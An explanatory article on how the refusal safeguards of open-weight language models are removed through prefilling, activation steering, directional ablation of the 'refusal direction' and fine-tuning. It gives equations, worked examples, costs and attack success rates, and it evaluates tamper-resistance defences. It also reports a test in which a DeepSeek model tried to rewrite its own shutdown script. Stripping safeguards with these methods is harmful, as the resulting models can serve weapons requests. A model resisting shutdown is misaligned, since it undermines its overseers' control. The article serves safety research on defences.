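# Activation-level tampering with open-weight language models, and which safeguards survive it

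## What someone who holds a model's weights can do

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon, and this training is the main safeguard included in the download. Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations after release in a way that weakens its safeguards. Activation-level tampering changes the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it reads a request, and can weaken refusal without retraining.

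Tampering matters more as open-weight models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a long calculation that takes in the text so far, split into pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred rounds.

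A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights, and they then stay fixed until someone changes them. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The file takes up about 61 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

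Activations are new every time. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. If h(n) is the stream as it enters layer n, and f is whatever that layer computes from it and from the streams of earlier tokens, then

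h(n + 1) = h(n) + f(h(n))

The stream is 2,880 numbers wide in gpt-oss. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for the Llama model with 8 billion weights, and a width of 8,192 and 80 layers for the one with 70 billion. After the last layer, each model converts its stream into probabilities for the next token.

Layers pass information to each other through this stream. If an early layer detects that a request is harmful, later layers can act on that only if the information is in the stream, where anyone who runs the model can read or overwrite it. A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a 2,880-dimensional space, so one can compute the direction from the average answered request to the average refused one. Researchers call this the refusal direction.

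Models usually learn to refuse late in training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and absorbs a great deal of knowledge, some of it hazardous. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and rewards for good answers to make refusal the likely response to a harmful request. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse at this stage. As a separate safeguard, it had also filtered hazardous biology text out of the pre-training data. Refusal training changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place. When Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama models of several sizes, the models' scores on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons hardly changed.

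### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude through a website has no access to the weights. Requests go to the company's computers, where trained refusal is one of several protections. Filters check requests and responses, and the company can watch for misuse and act on it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts. If a fault is found, the company can patch the model for everyone at once or withdraw it.

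Few of the safeguards around a hosted model still work once someone has downloaded the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but it is a separate program, and the user decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling such tools trivial. There is also no user account to close, and no one monitors the traffic.

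Much of a hosted product's apparent safety can come from protections outside the model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters active and 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails. The test did not cover harmful requests, but a person who downloads a model gets it without those guardrails.

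Release is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access once attackers had the weights. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but private copies remain and can reappear elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand attacks invented after the model's release.

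The distinction between open-weight and closed models is not absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work that removed a closed model's protections through such a service. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Still, the difference is large enough that DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires one approval to host a model and another to publish its weights.

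### The prompt, the activations and the weights

A person with a downloaded model can interfere at any of three levels.

The shallowest place to intervene is the prompt. Users of hosted chatbots already know about jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusal. Someone who runs the model themselves can also use prefilling, in which they write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue from there. Prefilling works because the model generates each token based on the text so far. Normally the model draws its first token from P(token | request), and refusal training has made the opening words of a refusal very probable at that point. With a prefill, it draws the next token from P(token | request, opening already written). If the opening already agrees to help, the model is much less likely to continue with a refusal.

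Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply for it, takes hardly any skill, no training data and only the computing power needed to run the model. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested it on 50 open-weight models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, resisted generic openings better but were still vulnerable to openings tailored to them.

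Someone who holds a model's weights can change its residual stream while it runs, without altering the request. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the stream, and directional ablation removes the stream's component along a chosen direction. Both require finding the right vector, and for refusal, comparing a small set of harmful and harmless requests is enough. Neither method requires training, so the computation needed is close to that of ordinary use. Implementing them from scratch takes some programming and linear algebra, but Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that freely available software now automates the work. A defence that relies on attackers lacking skill is therefore weak.

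The deepest level of tampering is changing the weights. The change is permanent, and the attacker can share the modified file. Some edits to weights need no training; directional ablation, for instance, has an equivalent that alters the weights permanently. Fine-tuning is a more general method, but it requires example answers to train on and hardware that can train the model as well as run it. Both requirements are modest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists one study that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200 of computing and another that undid safety training with roughly a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also degrades refusal, so users can weaken it by accident.

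In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted how many passes through the model each of their attacks used. Tampering with activations or weights took fewer passes than the best automated searches for a prompt. Prefilling takes even fewer, but researchers normally rely on the searches when they test a model through its inputs alone.

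### The attacker a safeguard has to withstand

Full internal access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations and the code that runs it. The relevant attacker has this access, can make unlimited attempts offline, and knows how the defence works. These assumptions are realistic because developers and academics publish their methods, and an attacker can study the defended model for as long as they like. With unlimited attempts, an attack that works once in a hundred tries is still useful on the attacker's own machine, though it would be nearly useless against a hosted service that closes accounts. Brugere and colleagues add that the defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts.

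This attacker usually lacks the resources to train a comparable model. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. An attacker who could pay for that would not need to defeat another developer's safeguards, because they could train their own model without any.

Published defences often assume an attacker weaker than someone who holds the weights. Brugere and colleagues leave out fine-tuning and do not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) examined safeguards that assume an attacker must fine-tune, and found them vulnerable to directional ablation and prefilling. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defended model and changes method accordingly, can therefore bypass these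 safeguards.

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful tampering onerous. Tamper resistance is a measure of how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard, or how much ability the model loses in the process. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can make tampering onerous enough. Some models resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to remove the safeguards, because the stripped model is as easy to copy as the original.

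### Measuring an attack or a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. The rate depends a good deal on how one counts answers.

Reported success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and how success is judged. Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants each, or 115 attempts per request. They report the success rate of the best single kind and, separately, the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts worked. The second figure is larger and describes an attacker who has time to keep trying. Even with no prefill, repetition alone led a version of DeepSeek-R1 to give a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts. To judge success, early studies searched replies for stock refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success because a reply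 without those phrases can still be useless. Newer work has a second AI model grade the replies. Struppek and colleagues used two graders and, for their main figures, counted a success only when both agreed.

A more serious problem is that a broken model looks safe. If a defence leaves the model unable to write coherently, the model can't give instructions for a weapon, so the attack appears to fail. Che and colleagues saw this with TAR, a training method meant to make a model resist tampering. After the strongest tampering attack, the TAR model answered only 36% of hazardous-biology questions correctly, while models with other defences answered 57% or more. But it often struggled with basic fluency, and its score for open-ended conversation was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original model. The damage was much less visible on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the score fell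 only from 0.64 to 0.54.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also makes a defence look better than it is. Brugere and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances of its own activations, on a small Llama model. It lowered the model's harm score to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model also refused 86% of the harmless requests in the test.

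Their remedy is to multiply the measures together:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU ÷ original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that answer the question asked, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The formula uses the lower of coherence and directness, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on the other. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal signal inside the model, scores about 0.42 overall, lower than the 0.47 for the model with no added defence. AMRA cut average harm across five attacks from about 0.50 to 0.06, but only 53% of replies were direct, and the MMLU score fell to 85% of the original.

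An average over attacks has its own weakness because a real attacker will choose whichever attack works best. Brugere and colleagues therefore also compute the composite from the most successful attack alone, which is the relevant figure for the threat model above.

The opposite mistake is to overestimate how dangerous a stripped model is. A model that has lost its abilities along with its refusals will comply with every request but give no useful help, yet a simple count of compliance would rate it as maximally dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the rate of compliance with dangerous requests by accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. This measure is better but still rough. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. The questions are also harmless in themselves,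 and a model may do worse on the dangerous questions they stand in for.

Fine-tuning that removed the safeguards typically made replies to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, a loss that did not show in multiple-choice accuracy. Ablating the refusal direction left the replies about as good as before.

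## The refusal direction and what happens when it is removed

Most research on the refusal direction builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in its activations. Removing it made the model far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

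### Computing the direction

The method, difference-in-means, compares two averages. Arditi and colleagues recorded a model's activations on harmful requests that it refused and on harmless requests that it answered. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

The activation for any one request also reflects its topic, length and wording. Those features vary within both groups, so they mostly cancel out in the averages, leaving whatever consistently separates the groups. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂.

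A difference between averages doesn't reveal what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and that the name "refusal direction" describes only what it does. They computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the most effective one. They present the result as proof that such a direction exists, and leave open how best to find it.

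### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation (informally "abliteration" when refusal is the target) removes the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction, and after ablation it is zero. Ablating the direction throughout the model tests whether refusal needs it. If the model still refuses, something else must be carrying the refusal. The opposite test adds the whole difference to the activations for a harmless request:

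x′ = x + r

If the model now refuses, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model whose stream has only two numbers. Suppose the mean activation is (5, 5) for refused requests and (2, 1) for answered ones. The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The refused mean extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along this direction, and the answered mean extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from the first and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the second:

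(5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

(2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

Both means land on the same point, so the classes no longer differ on average. Adding the direction moves the answered mean from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the refused mean was, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants.

Requests still differ from one another after ablation, because it removes only their component along r̂. A request that started at (6, 4), for example, ends at (1.92, −1.44). Ablation removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but only one of 4,096 in the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which helps explain why the model's other abilities survive.

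### Refusal and ability before and after

Before ablation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave a stock refusal phrase in 95% of its replies to harmful test requests. After ablation, it did so in 1%. A second AI model, used to check the replies for harmful content, rated 97% of them safe before ablation and 15% after. The two measures differ because some replies contain neither a refusal nor harmful content. For instance, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama 3 model answered that the Earth is round.

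Adding the direction instead of removing it made models refuse ordinary requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also ran a harder test with 159 harmful requests, using a grading model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

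| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the default system prompts doesn't account for the gap. Llama 2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant, but giving Llama 2's prompt to the ablated Qwen 7B lowered the attack success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama 2 seems to follow such instructions more closely, so it could still decline many requests after ablation. The system prompt offers little protection against someone who holds the weights, because they can delete it. The last column is the relevant one for this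 attacker.

General ability hardly changed. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9% on the MMLU exam before the edit and 79.8% after it, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. The average loss across such tests was under one percentage point. A few models lost more. Qwen 7B, for example, fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on the mathematics problems.

TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the one consistent exception. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on it. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for the secrecy. So the direction seems to affect some of a model's caution about false claims as well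 as its refusals.

The ablated Llama 3 8B could still write out its usual refusal sentence when asked for it, so the edit does not simply block those words.

### Making the edit permanent

Everything in the residual stream comes from the weights that write to it. If someone edits those weights so that none of their outputs has a component along r̂, the stream never contains one. Arditi and colleagues show algebraically that this edit is equivalent to removing the component while the model runs, so the results for one hold for the other. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), which applies ablation to a different problem, the refusal of harmless requests, states that adding a vector also has an equivalent weight edit.

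The refusal direction can be removed by tampering with either a model's activations or its weights, and the resulting models behave identically. Tampering with activations changes the software that runs the model and leaves the downloaded file intact. Tampering with weights changes the file itself, which anyone can then copy and run with ordinary software. Comparing the weights with the developer's original would therefore expose only weight tampering.

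### What later work confirmed and corrected

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) have since computed refusal directions for two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely each model's activations aligned with its refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the Llama model, the similarity was about 0.34 for harmful requests and 0.03 for benign ones.

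Their main subject was multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Llama often refused these questions when answering in its own words, but almost never when it only had to pick a letter. In the multiple-choice version, even the questions it usually refused had a similarity of only about 0.035, close to the benign level. Removing the direction left its letter choices essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction carries a signal about refusal and not the answer. This also fits Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that removing safeguards barely alters multiple-choice scores, since the safeguard was hardly active in that format.

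*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the ablation on OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score for judging whether actions were right or wrong stayed about the same, at 0.73 against 0.75. The starting refusal rate was low, so this is a weaker test of the attack than the original experiments. It is better evidence that the model can still tell that a request is wrong after it stops refusing.

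The effect also appears in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), intervening along a single direction cut the refusal rate of one such model, LLaDA, from about 98% to between 0% and 16%.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, corrected the mathematics. Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, but zero has no special meaning to the model. In the two-number example, answered requests extend 2 along the direction on average, and ablation moves them to 0 along with everything else. Marshall and colleagues instead reset the component to its average for answered requests:

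x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · m) r̂

where m is the mean activation for answered requests. In the example both means then land on (2, 1), a normal activation for a request that the model answers. The difference can matter a great deal. Plain ablation made one recurrent model, which has a different design from a transformer, produce strings of nonsense, and the corrected version gave coherent text. This is a reason for care when a defended model breaks down under ablation, because the failure may come from a crude attack and not from a strong defence.

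Researchers disagree about where the refusal direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from finished chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which had only been pre-trained. They found that harmful requests already aligned with it in the base models and harmless ones did not, and concluded that safety training reuses something the base model has. Reblitz-Richardson computed a separate direction in OLMo-3's base model and compared it with the finished model's. The cosine similarity was only 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would give, and it didn't grow over the last stage of pre-training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

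These results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different questions and different models. A base model could separate harmful from harmless requests along many directions, and post-training could then attach refusal to one that was not the most prominent before.

Refusal can also depend on more than one direction. The smaller gpt-oss model reasons in writing before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning can lead it to refuse or to comply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request and declining one too vague to answer.

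### Steering for other purposes

Ablating and adding the refusal direction belong to a wider set of methods that change behaviour by editing activations. Activation steering in general adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

Developers and researchers use steering to make models more truthful, less prone to flattery or more consistent in format. They often compute v the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the average activation without a trait from the average activation with it.

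Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes only the component each activation has along the refusal direction. Subtracting r in the two-number example takes the refused mean from (5, 5) to (2, 1), as an attacker would want. But it also takes the answered mean from (2, 1) to (−1, −3), far from anything the model normally computes. Arditi and colleagues saw this side effect in Llama 3 8B. Subtraction and ablation both reduced stock refusals to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on text typical of its own replies from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

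Steering can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples to build two vectors, one to make models more willing to answer harmless requests and one to make them reply in the JSON data format. The first cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised that share from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B.

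The damage was greater when an attacker also searched for a jailbreak prompt. Against Llama 2 7B, an automated search succeeded 77% of the time on its own, 95% with the first vector in place, and about 89% with the JSON vector.

A simple model of refusal shows how a formatting vector could do this. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score w · x exceeds some threshold, where w is the direction it uses to detect harm. Steering changes the score by α(w · v), so any vector that points partly against w makes refusal less likely, whatever its purpose. If w is (0.6, 0.8), adding the vector (−2, 0) lowers the score of every request by 1.2, and the model answers harmful requests that were just above the threshold. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's probabilities most in the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually commits to refusing or answering in those tokens,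 and prefilling exploits this too.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the role of overlap directly. They steered six models for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as sycophancy and openness. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, but without a jailbreak prompt the change was usually under 15 points. The effects didn't always match the traits' meaning. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made models refuse more.

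A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success much better than the meaning of its trait did. Under one type of jailbreak prompt, overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average effect shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that most of the effect remained because other directions also matter for safety, or because later layers rebuild the removed part. In either case, a developer can't make a steering vector safe just by subtracting its overlap with one refusal direction.

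Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering with even random vectors could break a model's safety training. A user who steers a downloaded model for ordinary reasons may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, just as fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can.

Text alone can have a similar effect on the activations. Arditi and colleagues tested a string of apparent nonsense that usually stopped a small Qwen model from refusing harmful requests when added to them. With the string added, activations for harmful requests had about as small a component along the refusal direction as those for harmless requests. Parts of the model that normally attended to the request attended to the string instead. The experiment covered only one string and one model, but the result suggests that some jailbreak prompts suppress the same signal that ablation deletes.

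### Why the method costs so little

Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, compared with up to $200 for the fine-tuning attack on a Llama model of the same size.

Ablation needs no training because the model already has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in order to refuse only the harmful ones. The attacker only has to find that distinction in the residual stream, by estimating one vector from average activations. This method, called difference-in-means, needs only the requests, not the examples of harmful answers that fine-tuning requires.

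A model can comply with a harmful request even when its activations show that the request is harmful. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages and trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models. For languages such as Hindi and Turkish, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests well, but the models often complied because the activations didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the information about harm faded in the later layers.

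Recognising harm and refusing are therefore partly separate steps, and ablation needs to disable only refusal. Ablation can't give the model knowledge that the model didn't learn in pre-training.

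## Localized and distributed safeguards, and the argument that localized ones fail

Ablation succeeds because refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Such refusal is a localized safeguard, meaning that its effect depends on a small, identifiable part of the model's activations or weights. In a distributed safeguard, many parts do the same job, so removing any one of them leaves most of the protection working.

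Ordinary refusal training tends to produce localized safeguards, but a developer can also train for redundancy. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a method that switches off the neurons that matter most for refusal and trains the model to refuse without them, so other neurons learn to produce refusals. The method then finds those neurons and switches them off too.

### Four meanings of "localized"

A safeguard can be localized in four ways. It may depend on only a few dimensions of activation space, as refusal depends on the refusal direction. It may sit in a few of the model's layers, or in a small share of its weights. Or it may be separable, meaning an attacker can remove it and keep the model's other abilities.

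A safeguard that occupies few dimensions isn't always confined to few layers. The refusal direction is a single dimension, but Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer and token position. This means an attacker can remove refusal without knowing which layers matter, though it doesn't prove that every layer helps to produce refusal.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) looked for the layers that matter for refusal by transplanting weights in two model families. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Refusal transferred mostly with the MLP weights, and layers 8 to 11 were repeatedly the most important. The experiments show where the model stores what it needs for refusal, but not how it uses it.

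A safeguard can depend on a very small part of a model and still not be separable, because the model needs the same part for other things. The clearest example involves a model's weight matrices. A weight matrix is a sum of simple components, called ranks, each of which writes to one direction. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed the single rank most important for safe replies, out of 4,096, from the weight matrices of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

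### How few weights refusal depends on

Wei and colleagues published this work a few months before the first paper on the refusal direction. They wanted the smallest set of weights that served safety and nothing else. For each weight W they estimated how much the model's prediction error L would change if they set that weight to zero:

importance = |W × ∂L/∂W|

They calculated this once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary ones. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed refusal, but accuracy dropped to about 0.35. Removing only those that did not also score highly on ordinary answers, less than 3% of all weights, pushed the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

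The same approach worked better on ranks. When six safety ranks were removed, excluding their overlap with ordinary ability, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use, and its accuracy stayed at 0.58. These success rates are probably too high, because they count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The experiments covered only two Llama 2 models.

If refusal depends on so few weights, an obvious defence is to stop those weights from changing. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the 7-billion-weight model's most safety-critical weights and fine-tuning the rest on harmless examples. Without freezing, such fine-tuning weakens refusal by accident. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

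| Share of weights held fixed | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the safety-critical weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against fine-tuning on a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. An attacker who fine-tunes doesn't have to find the safeguard first, which matters for any defence that relies on hiding it or spreading it out. Someone with full internal access could also unfreeze the weights.

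In contrast, they also found that information about harm was spread widely through the model, although refusal depended on a much smaller part of it. They trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. More than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the best-scoring heads was a less effective attack than removing the isolated weights.

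### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. At the last token of the user's request, the activations group by whether the request is harmful. The software then adds a few template tokens to mark the end of the user's turn, and at the last of these, the activations group by whether the model goes on to refuse.

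Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone can't distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". In their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they report that adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

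A reader of the post noted in the comments that the refusal direction might also promote "No", since the word resembles the start of a refusal. The unchanged "No" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a direction that merely promoted refusal wouldn't produce it.

How separate the two signals are depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. It found the same general structure in five model families. A jailbreak prompt that gives the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, while one that disguises the request as code lowered both. The harm signal reappeared while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it.

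Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harm signal, and they propose using that signal as a built-in detector. On one Qwen model, the detector caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

A detector that reads a durable harm signal is useful for a hosted model, but someone who downloads the model can switch the detector off like any other filter. The signal offers protection only if some component acts on it, and an attacker can remove that component.

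### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report finding many refusal directions, not just one. Instead of averaging activations, they started with a random direction and optimised it for three effects: ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

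Ablating the optimised directions worked about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and did less damage. Arditi and colleagues had found that ablation consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The optimised directions reduced that loss by 40% on average. A poor estimate of the direction therefore caused part of the loss, and refusal is more separable from the model's other behaviour than the first experiments suggested.

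Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They describe each region as a cone, built from N basis directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λ is zero or more and at least one is positive

In three dimensions, if b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), which would need a negative λ.

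They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each separately. The weakest directions did worse as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gains from extra dimensions stopped at four.

The cone corrects the one-direction account, but it doesn't make refusal distributed. Ablating almost any one direction in the cone disables much of the model's refusal, whereas ablating one would achieve little if several directions carried refusal redundantly. The cone therefore gives an attacker more targets. Even removing all five of its dimensions would take away only about 0.1% of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

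It may seem odd that ablating one direction can disable refusal when others at right angles to it remain. If r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r untouched:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

But this is true only at the layer where the ablation happens. Suppose v is (1, 0), r is (0, 1) and the activation is (3, 2). Ablating v gives (0, 2), and the component along r is still 2. If the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, the component along r would grow to 3.5 without ablation, but with ablation it stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models, where ablating one refusal direction weakened another in the later layers even though the two were at right angles.

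They therefore applied a stricter test, looking for pairs of directions where ablating either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions. Ablating any one of them was less effective than ablating the difference-in-means direction. But in the small Gemma model, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone.

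These independent directions are the closest thing to a distributed safeguard in an ordinary model. They provide limited redundancy, because ablating four directions takes hardly more work than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target answers for every search, and they caution that other mechanisms may remain undiscovered.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

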